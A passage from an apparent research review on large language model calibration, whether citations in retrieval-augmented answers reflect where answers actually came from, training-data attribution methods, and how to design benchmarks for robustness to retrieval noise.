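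Confidence scores are also poor in many models without special training. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. The problem may lie partly in how models express their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, but that signal was almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two made the stated confidence more accurate.

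That repair may work least well on the most troublesome errors, those the model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew to 72 billion parameters, but consistent errors did not, and sometimes became slightly more common. If that trend continues, consistent errors will make up a growing share of stronger models' mistakes.

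Every detection method they tried did worse on these errors. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

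Checking for disagreement did slightly worse than guessing, as expected when all the samples agree. INTRALIGN has some protection because its training targets use the correct answers, so a consistently wrong passage gets a target of 0. But when a user asks a new question, no correct answer is available, and the model has to rely on its own weights to judge whether a familiar-seeming fact is true. The third row suggests that those weights hold less information about an error when the error is consistent.

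A second model helps because models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues' classifier needs access to the internal activity of both models, which companies don't usually provide for commercial systems. A simpler version would have a second model answer the question independently and lower the confidence if the two answers disagree, though it would miss errors that the models share.

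Checking the recited passage against outside documents avoids this dependence on what models remember, but it also makes the recited reference less necessary. If the checker finds a page that dates the treaty to 3 September 1783, the system can correct the answer and cite that page. The recited passage would then have served mainly as a better search query, as background passages did in Chen and colleagues' PAIRS system. If the checker finds nothing, perhaps because the fact is obscure or for the same reason the original search failed, the reader can judge the answer only by its confidence score.

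## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

A citation can show that a document supports an answer without showing that the answer came from it. Suppose a model learned in training that Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783, and a retrieved passage gives the same year. The model may write "1783" and cite the passage without having used it, and the reader sees the same text either way. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by editing the passages and by examining the model's internal activity. These methods can show whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, but none can yet reliably identify the source of a single answer when memory and passage agree.

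### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A post-rationalised citation fails the third condition. The model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, perhaps just by matching words. In the paper's example, the model has to name the capital of Germany. One passage states that it is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already knows the answer might cite either one. Both citations would be post-rationalised, and the second would also be wrong.

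Some systems post-rationalise by design, because software adds the citations to a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues tested a model that writes its own citations. According to *Cited but Unused*, they inserted a statement the model had already written into a passage with no evidence for it, then checked whether the model cited that passage. They found that 12% to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, depending on the condition. The highest rate came from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use.

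One could object that a claim's origin doesn't matter as long as the cited passage supports it. *Cited but Unused* replies that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree, but this seems too strong. If a reliable page independently gives the date that the model remembers, the two together are better evidence than either alone.

An answer's origin matters more when the cited page changes. If an editor corrects a date, a model that reads the page will give the new date, while a model that relies on memory may repeat the old one and still cite the page. Origin also matters in fields such as law and medicine, where Wallat and colleagues point out that documents can be too complex for a simple check of whether they support the answer. A reader may then trust the citation because it suggests that the model consulted the document.

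### Changing the date in every passage

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge measure origin with a substitution test:

1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. The software replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, for example changing 1783 to 1811.
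3. The model answers the same question again, using the altered passages.
4. If the new answer gives 1811, the test counts the claim as coming from the passages. If it still gives 1783, the claim came from memory. Answers that give neither number don't count.

The test skips any number that appears in the question, because the model could copy it from there.

When the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 but cited two of those passages. When they dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered "June 29, 1967", which is absurd but faithfully cited.

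These are the results for 800 ASQA questions per model, with five passages each:

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
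| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

The models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from. Within the Qwen family, the rate of citing claims from memory rises with size, though the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are uncertain. The Llama model's rate is nearly double that of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size isn't the only factor. The test didn't include models above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the rise continues in frontier systems.

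An early version of the test gave higher rates because it changed the passages but not their titles. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Human annotators exposed the problem when they disagreed with the automatic labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Other experiments that replace names or dates in passages could have the same flaw.

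### What the substitution test measures

The result also depends on how far the software moves the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject evidence that places the Seljuk Empire in the nineteenth century, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest change to the date is the fairest version of the test, because the model has little reason to reject the false date unless it has memorized the true one. The prompt also affected the 7B model's rate, which was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

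In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false date, objected that the source looked wrong and also stated the date it remembered. The test was not designed for such answers and counts them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a later check, the majority view of three annotators matched the automatic label for 82.8% of answers, and these mixed answers caused most of the disagreements. They are arguably better for a reader than either date alone, because they reveal the conflict.

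A more basic limit is that altering the passages can't show where the original answer came from. If a model switches from 1783 to 1811, the altered passages clearly determined its second answer, but it may have relied on memory for the first, when the passages agreed with it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of these it still followed the altered text. In the original run, either its memory or the passages could have produced the answer to these claims.

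The test is therefore best at predicting whether a model's answer would change if the documents changed. That is useful for anyone who maintains a document collection, but it doesn't fully explain where the original answer came from.

### Can cheaper detectors find claims from memory?

The substitution test requires a second answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues compared it with ten methods that need less computation. They scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well it tells claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect).

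| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's predictions at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute to the claim's probability | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which compares whole answers | 0.46 |

One of the two best methods uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model gives each possible next token $w$ a probability $p(w)$, the entropy is:

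$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

The method measures how much the passages reduce the entropy at the disputed number. Suppose that, without passages, the model gives 1783 a probability of 90% and 1782 a probability of 10%. Its entropy is about 0.33. If it instead gives ten different years a probability of 10% each, its entropy is about 2.3. A passage that raises one year's probability to nearly 100% reduces the entropy far more in the second case. A small reduction suggests that the model could already produce the date from memory.

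But a model that can produce a date from memory doesn't always do so. Among the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The detector can therefore do fairly well just by identifying claims the model can produce without passages. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at those claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65. It also fell, from 0.76 to 0.67, when the detector had to check every number in an answer without being told which one was in dispute.

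This isn't accurate enough for a useful warning system. Suppose that missing a claim from memory costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, and that a share $p$ of the warnings are correct. The average gain per warning is:

$$pc - (1-p) = p(1+c) - 1$$

Warnings are worthwhile only if $p > 1/(1+c)$. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, more than half the warnings must be correct, but the best detector never exceeded 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and warnings would reduce the total harm from errors by about 32% for the 14B model. The false alarms might be acceptable in a system that only asks the reader to check a source, since each one wastes little more than the reader's time.

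### Why checking support does not reveal origin

Entailment models did surprisingly badly in this test, given that a claim from memory contradicts the passages after the substitution and a good checker should detect that. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 cases from memory, but in 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages, so a simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the entailment model gave the claims from memory a slightly higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21). Three other entailment models did little better than chance.

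Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the altered passages disagree with its answer. The entailment models seem to have failed to detect the false dates, perhaps because everything else in the passage matched.

Their argument does apply to ordinary use. If the model's memory and the passage both give 1783, the passage supports the claim wherever the model got it, so even a perfect support checker would approve the citation. A better entailment model could pass the substitution test and still be unable to detect post-rationalisation on real pages.

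### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might contain information that its text does not. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar document about another subject. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

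They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. For each copy, they measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. If $L$ is that preference, the effect of copying activity from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

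A score of 1 means the copied activity fully restores the preference for a citation. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model had apparently marked the name as also appearing in the document. The model's activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that it can run in parallel with answering. The reliance on shallow cues is plausible, but the irrelevant sentences in their test were about other subjects, so the model could succeed just by matching the name. Testing with a sentence such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would show whether the model cites any document that mentions the right country. The claim about parallel processes is less certain because they didn't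 map how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that citing and answering are separate.

The researchers found parts of the model that control whether it cites a document. Strengthening some of them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. These adjustments could make a system cite more consistently, but they would not make the citations faithful, because they don't make the model use the documents it cites.

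In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model had seen a document in training. They compared the internal activity of nine models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt. A classifier could use the differences to separate passages from before March 2017, which they treated as seen, from passages after February 2018, which they treated as unseen. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. But these models' training data extends well past 2018, so many of the "unseen" passages may have been in it, and the classifier could have been detecting the age of the text.

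A later paper by the same team, also titled *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), used a much better test because the developers of the Pythia models had published the exact order of their training data, so the researchers knew which documents each model had seen. The AUROC was 0.505 to 0.510, no better than chance. The five Pythia models tested have at most 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models could differ. Even a perfect test of whether a model had seen a document in training would not show where its answer came from, because a model can read an answer in the prompt that it had also seen in training.

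Yu and colleagues had more success with conflicts, where a passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. On 777 questions, the size of the change in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity predicted whether the model would follow the passage, with an AUROC of 0.98. In another test, they shifted the activity in a fixed direction, which switched 24 of 110 answers from memory to the passage and had little effect on answers to questions without a conflict.

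Llama kept its remembered answer over the passage's much more often in some tests than in others, so no single figure describes how much a model relies on memory. The rate was 31% in one set of questions (37 of 120), 6% in another (43 of 779) and 15.7% in the substitution test.

Yu and colleagues state that their experiments do not show whether an answer came from memory or from the passage when the two agree. If the question, passage and answer would be identical either way, no analysis of that text alone can determine which source the model used. That requires further evidence about the model's computation.

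### Training a classifier on known sources

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to obtain that evidence without using conflicts. They tested whether each model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing it. They removed the names the model could supply, so that it had to rely on memory, and left in the others, so that it had to get them from the passage. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell the two cases apart.

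The probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two other sets of questions, a simple linear probe identified the expected source 92% to 99% of the time. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording accounts for some but not most of the probe's performance.

The probe might also rely on another shortcut, detecting whether the answer is in the prompt rather than whether the model used it, because in the training examples the answer appears there only when the model has to read it. Brink and colleagues tested this by putting the answer into an unrelated context when the model already knew it. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe evidently detects more than the presence of the answer, but adding the answer still makes it less reliable.

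The most important test used questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe classed 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the probe detects more than what the model has memorized. However, nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the 87.1% can't be checked. One could combine the two approaches by running the probe on the original passages and then replacing the date. If the claims the probe assigned to memory were also the ones that stayed the same when the date changed, there would be much better reason to trust the probe.

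Despite these doubts, probes could help a system decide when to search again. When the model needed its memory but the probe indicated that the model was using irrelevant text, the risk of error rose by up to about 70%. But using the correct source doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and each model needs its own probe.

### Retrieved text passed off as memory

A model can also make the opposite mistake and present something it has just read as if it came from memory. Suppose it cannot recall when the two countries signed the treaty, but finds 1783 in a retrieved document. It might then write the date as a recited reference with a confidence of 0.8. The reader loses a source they could have checked, and the confidence score is misleading because the model did not recall the date.

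Shen and colleagues call this plagiarism. They looked for it in questions where the documents supported the answer but every sample from the model's memory had been wrong. If a recited reference nevertheless supported the answer, they assumed that the model had copied or rewritten a document. They averaged the share of such references over the questions:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
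|---|---|---|
| POSTCITE | 0.154 | 0.128 |
| RAEL prompt only | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| INTRALIGN | 0.054 | 0.105 |

INTRALIGN greatly reduced relabelling in the smaller model but hardly changed it in the larger one. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned more from the preference for convincing and concise references, which made it more likely to rewrite poor documents. If so, training a model to write attractive references can make the references' labels less accurate. Shen and colleagues chose not to penalise relabelling because a good rewrite may help the reader. This reason is weak because the model could give the same rewrite and still name the document.

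The rates are rough. A few samples can miss a fact that the model occasionally produces from memory, which would make references that weren't copied look copied. The formula also appears to check support for the model's own answer, which may be wrong, so some references counted as copied could be invented. But the measure also misses copied details that don't support the answer.

### Does naming a training document reveal more?

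An internal citation raises the same problem over a much longer period. The model may name a training document that contains the fact, but it could have learned the fact from other documents. Three methods of tracing an answer to training data are easy to confuse:

- *Fact attribution* finds documents that state the fact.
- *Influence methods* estimate how the model's output would change if its training had left out a document.
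- *Text matching* finds training documents that share exact wording with the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models.

For a question $x$ and answer $y$, one can write the influence of document $d$ in a training collection $D$ as:

$$I(d) = \log p_D(y \mid x) - \log p_{D \setminus d}(y \mid x)$$

The second term is the log-probability from a model trained without $d$. Retraining a large model for every document would take too much compute, so influence methods usually estimate the difference from gradients, which measure how each training example changes the model's weights.

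If a thousand pages in the training data give the date of the Treaty of Paris, each one supports the answer, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A page that never mentions the treaty could have more influence by teaching the model how to answer questions about dates. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter model that BM25, a keyword search method, was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that influenced the prediction. The two kinds of passage became more similar as models grew and trained on more text.

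OLMoTrace doesn't need to estimate influence, but a long match proves only that the wording was in the training data, not that the model learned the answer there. OLMoTrace also misses documents that state the fact in different words.

Huang and colleagues present internal citations as a way to link outputs to training data, and mention the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act as a motivation. The case for Active Indexing is that it joins fact attribution to influence. The model practises each fact together with the title of its document, so the title it cites should belong to a document that supports the fact and that the model learned the fact from.

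A correct citation is the most convincing evidence of where an answer came from in RepliQA, because its documents are invented. If the model gives a specific detail and cites the right document, it probably learned the detail from that document or from practice questions about it, though it could have guessed correctly.

The argument is much weaker for facts the model had already learned. On SciQAG's scientific papers, Active Indexing greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's citations but barely changed its answers. The model mostly learned to name papers for answers it could already give. Those papers may have influenced it during its original training, but the citations are not evidence that they did.

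The earlier test of naming RepliQA documents supports the same conclusion. The model chose the right title more often when given the correct answer by the researchers than when given its own answer, so it can name a source for an answer it did not produce. The backward practice items teach this skill, which helps readers find a supporting document. But a model with this skill could just as easily add a suitable title to an answer it had learned elsewhere.

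Active Indexing is therefore better described as fact attribution from memory. If the model could have learned the fact from only one document, the cited document is also the one that influenced the answer, but Huang and colleagues don't test in their main experiments whether this holds more generally.

A version of the substitution test could show whether an answer depended on the document it cites. Researchers could put the same invented fact in two documents, train a model with Active Indexing, and note which document it cites. They could then train a second copy without the cited document or its practice questions. If the second copy gave the same answer and cited the other document, the first citation would have identified a source that supported the answer, but the answer would not have depended on it.

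## How should robustness to retrieval noise be tested?

A good test introduces one fault at a time, because different faults make different demands on a model. It also measures how much of the needed evidence remains and scores answers and citations together. Suppose the question is when Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris. If the tester removes the page with the date, the model has to recall 1783 or say that it can't answer. If the tester adds a page about the 1763 treaty, the model has to ignore it. If the tester changes 1783 to 1785 on the right page, the model has to choose between the page and its memory.

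### What each kind of noise isolates

| How the tester creates noise | What it mainly tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mix a weak and a strong retriever | Realistic search errors | Several faults change at once |
| Ask each question with and without evidence | Missing evidence | Leaves out questions whose evidence is hard to find |
| Replace passages with irrelevant ones | Distraction | May also remove the evidence |
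| Add irrelevant passages | Distraction | Also lengthens the prompt |
| Rewrite passages in a less credible style | Sensitivity to style | May also change the facts |
| Plant false values | Choice between memory and text | The right choice is open to debate |

Mixing retrievers, as Huang and colleagues did, comes closest to ordinary use because every document is one that a real search returned. But the resulting scale of retrieval quality doesn't carry over to other collections, because the gap between retrievers varies. In Cho and Lee's tests, BM25 found every necessary fact for 44.2% of Wikipedia questions, compared with 86.5% for a dense retriever from OpenAI. For patents, the gap was much smaller, at 55.6% and 61.5%. A retrieval quality of 0.2 describes how the tester chose the documents, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often those documents contained the answer.

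Shen and colleagues ask each question with and without a supporting passage, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one set of questions being harder. However, they dropped every question for which none of the top 100 Wikipedia passages supported the answer, and a real search is most likely to fail on those questions.

Tests that raise the proportion of irrelevant text either replace retrieved text or add to it. *TRIO* (2026) replaces one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked 998th to 1,000th, and *ReFilter* (2026) replaces 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with medical articles from Wikipedia. If a replaced passage contained the answer, the model also loses its evidence. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) adds random documents to the top five until they make up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. This keeps the evidence,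 but reaching 70% takes about 12 extra documents, which makes the prompt more than three times as long. A test could avoid both problems by always supplying ten passages, one of which contains the evidence, and varying only the other nine.

Random text is also too easy to reject. A passage about heart surgery is unlikely to mislead a model about a peace treaty, and Wu and colleagues found that off-topic documents slightly improved accuracy. A system that stays accurate when 70% of its retrieved text is random may still fail on a single page about the wrong treaty. High-ranking passages that lack the answer are a much better test.

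Shen and colleagues warn that their Reddit-style rewrites may not resemble real low-quality sources. The rewriting may also have introduced errors, so an entailment model could check whether each rewritten passage still supports the answer. GPT-4o could also rewrite the originals in a neutral style. If accuracy fell as much with the neutral versions, the informal style would not be the cause.

To test robustness to false values, *NOVA* has a language model write five convincing passages per question and state the wrong answer each one supports. The tester can then count how often a system repeats a planted answer, which is more informative than counting its errors.

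Tests that use planted values also need a control for unfamiliar content. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names and other entities in documents with fictitious ones, then asked questions that the altered text could answer. When the answers changed along with the entities, every model did worse than on the original documents, with drops of around 10% on questions that required inference. Part of the damage from a planted value may therefore come from unfamiliar content rather than a conflict with memory. Comparing partly altered documents with wholly fictitious ones, as *MemoReason* does, helps separate the two causes.

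### What these designs miss

None of these designs covers a document that changes after the model has trained on it. If the model repeats a date that has since changed and cites the page, a checker that uses the training copy scores the citation as fully correct, but a reader who opens the page finds a different date. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by removing time-sensitive questions from one of their three question sets. Removing them suits a test of missing evidence, but it makes citing from memory look safer than it would be in a changing collection.

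*Engram Injection* (2026), a study of how models store facts that change, offers a way to test this. It uses 100 invented facts with dates spread over 180 days, as well as pairs of old and new values, and determines the correct answer from the date of each question. For citations, a tester could train a model on invented documents, revise one value in half of them, and ask about all of them with and without the current versions in the prompt. Without the unchanged half, a model could do well by rejecting everything it learned in training. The tester should check each cited title against both the old and the new text.

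Noise can also enter through the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) altered 3,610 questions from a standard test set by adding a false premise, a false claim that the user sincerely believes, or an unrelated sentence. A question with a false premise, such as "Why did Britain wait until 1785 to sign the Treaty of Paris?", could cause errors in both the search and the model's answer, even if every page in the collection is accurate.

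All six designs also give the model a fixed set of passages. An agent that can search again might recover from a bad result or, as Astaraki and colleagues found, base its later searches on the wrong subject. A better test for an agent would put the fault in the search index and let the agent search as usual.

### Is the memory–retrieval comparison fair?

Huang and colleagues' experiment is the most direct comparison of citing from memory and from retrieval, but only the memory-only system was trained for the task. The memory-only accuracy of 31.9% matches the score of Qwen-2.5-7B after Active Indexing, which identifies that model, but the paper doesn't name the model used in the retrieval-only condition. If it was the same trained model, its retrieval-only score includes some help from memory. If it was a different model, part of the gap between the two systems may reflect the choice of model.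 Either could change the point at which retrieval overtakes memory.

The evidence is mixed on whether training would have raised the retrieval-only score. Hybrid Joint trained with retrieved documents and still scored 3 points lower than retrieval alone at a quality of 1.0. However, half of its training examples used documents from the weaker retriever, which may have taught it to rely on documents too little. A fairer experiment would start from one base model and train a memory-only version and a retrieval-only version on the same questions. In their study of temporary weights, Tang and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed worked examples from every method, reasoning that examples can teach a model the task's patterns and make it look more knowledgeable.

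Limiting the memory-only system to real titles prevents it from inventing references, the best-known failure of citing from memory. Its citation scores therefore apply only where software can enforce a complete list of titles. The task is still much harder than citing retrieved documents, because the model chooses among tens of thousands of titles instead of five documents. When the right document is among the five, a random choice is correct 20% of the time. Testers should report results with and without the title limit, along with the share of titles generated without it that don't exist.

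### How scoring can change the result

Huang and colleagues accept only one reference document for each single-fact question, which understates citation precision. The model trained only on RepliQA cited another supporting document in 7% of cases, and counting these as correct would raise its precision from 46.7% to roughly 54%. The researchers did not run the same check on the retrieval-only system, which may also have cited valid alternatives, so it isn't clear which system's precision is understated more.

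The problem would be far worse in a repetitive collection. Cho and Lee found that 1.4% of the facts in their Wikipedia collection also appeared in another passage, compared with 63.2% in company financial reports. To address this, they split documents into single facts, use embeddings to find similar facts elsewhere, and use a language model to identify equivalent ones. Any passage that contains an equivalent fact then counts as correct evidence.

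Scoring long answers depends on an entailment model, which makes errors of its own. Huang and colleagues check each chunk of a document separately, so a claim can fail when its evidence is spread over two chunks. Entailment models can also overlook a changed date, as they did in the substitution test. When the tester has planted a false value, simply searching the answer for that value is safer.

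Scoring answers by word overlap gives systems trained on short answers an advantage unrelated to knowledge. Tang and colleagues object to this method because it penalises length. If the reference answer is "1783", a model that writes "They signed it in 1783" has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.33, while a model that writes "1783" scores 1.0. Tang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge correctness, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 300 answers.

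An entailment model can also judge answers more accurately than exact matching does. In Shen and colleagues' human evaluation, its false-negative rate was 6.2%, compared with 11.2% for exact matching, and its false-positive rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.5%. These error rates are about as large as the differences between Huang and colleagues' two hybrids, so a small lead could depend on the scoring method.

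### Why one average misleads

An average across noise levels assumes that each level is equally common in use. Huang and colleagues' hybrids show how much this matters. Joint leads Fallback by 3.2 points at a retrieval quality of 0.2 and trails it by 3.3 points at 1.0. If a share $w$ of queries has poor retrieval and the rest have good retrieval, Joint is the better choice only if:

$$3.2\,w - 3.3\,(1-w) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \frac{3.3}{6.5} \approx 51\%$$

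The best of the four systems changes with the mix:

| Queries with poor retrieval | Memory only | Retrieval only | Joint | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 90% | 31.9% | 24.0% | 38.4% | 35.9% |

A plain average of the two conditions matches the middle row, where the hybrids look interchangeable. An organisation with a good search system would do better with Fallback. Joint would do worse than retrieval alone if fewer than about 16% of queries had poor retrieval.

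The 51% threshold is much less certain than it looks. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, and the conflict-slice results imply that the two hybrids differ on at least 15% of questions with good retrieval and 8% with poor retrieval. Even at those minimum rates, chance variation could put the threshold anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. An organisation also can't easily estimate its own $w$, because it would have to decide which of its queries resemble a mix of one dense document and four from BM25. It could much more easily check how often its search finds the evidence.

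Averages can also hide a sharp drop in accuracy. In *TRIO*'s experiment, Search-R1, a model trained to reason and search, answered an average of 8.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly. With one irrelevant passage out of five, it scored 15.3%, better than the 14.1% for TRIO-4B, one of the paper's own models. With three irrelevant passages, Search-R1 fell to 1.4%, while TRIO-4B still scored 12.8%.

The same noise lowered Search-R1's score on Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, only from 19.2% to 16.0%. IRCoT, an older method, improved from 15.2% to 19.2% on Bamboogle as the noise increased. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so that gain is five more correct answers and is probably chance. A robustness test needs several question sets, each with enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance.

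### A concrete protocol

The following protocol would address most of these problems:

1. *Start from one base model.* Train memory-only, retrieval-only and hybrid versions on the same practice questions. Include a version that has never trained on the collection, to show how many answers a model can guess.
2. *Measure evidence recall for every question.* This is the share of the necessary facts that the retrieved passages contain, counting equivalent passages as correct. Report results separately for questions with none, some and all of the facts. An average isn't enough, since BM25 found 59.9% of the necessary facts in Cho and Lee's financial reports but the complete set for only 36.1% of questions.
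3. *Add one fault at a time.* At each level of recall, test near-miss passages, false values, a less credible style and revised documents. Keep the number and length of the passages the same.
4. *Score answers and citations together.* The main result should be the share of answers that are both correct and fully supported by their citations. Citation precision and recall should appear beside it, since a system can do well on citations while answering wrongly.
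5. *Report accuracy on each conflict slice.* The slices need enough questions. At a retrieval quality of 1.0, only 83 of Huang and colleagues' questions were ones that memory alone got right, so Joint's score of 51.8% on them could be off by about 11 points.
6. *Separate good refusals from bad ones.* Count refusals on questions that neither memory nor the documents can answer, and count them again on questions that at least one source can answer. A system that refuses everything would look perfect on the first count alone.
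7. *Check confidence at each level of recall.* Report both calibration error and AUROC, because a confidence score that works with good evidence may fail without it.
8. *Test origin on a sample.* Run the substitution test on about 200 answers, with small changes to dates. If 10% of the claims come from memory, a sample of that size gives the rate to within about 4 points.
9. *Include the cost.* Report the training cost $T$, the cost per question $c$ and the share $s$ of answers that are correct and supported. Over $N$ questions, each such answer costs:

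$$\frac{T/N + c}{s}$$

With these results, readers can calculate a score for their own search system. If a share $p_r$ of its queries has evidence recall $r$, and the tested system gives a correct, supported answer to a share $s_r$ of such queries, the expected overall score is:

$$S = \sum_r p_r\, s_r$$

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test questions match the real ones, but it is more useful than an average over arbitrary noise levels.

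Existing benchmarks supply several parts of such a test. Cho and Lee's RedQA (2026) has labels for evidence recall that account for repeated facts. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* supplies faulty questions, and *MemoReason* supplies a control for unfamiliar content. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses an older benchmark, RGB, which separately tests how models handle irrelevant text, missing knowledge and contradictions, and how well they combine documents. None of these focuses on citations from memory, which Huang and colleagues' CitePretrainBench is designed to test.

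The easiest improvement would be to add evidence recall to Huang and colleagues' comparison. Each RepliQA question has one reference document, so software would only have to check whether that document was among the five the model received. The results could then show how each system performs with and without the reference document, instead of only at different mixes of two retrievers.
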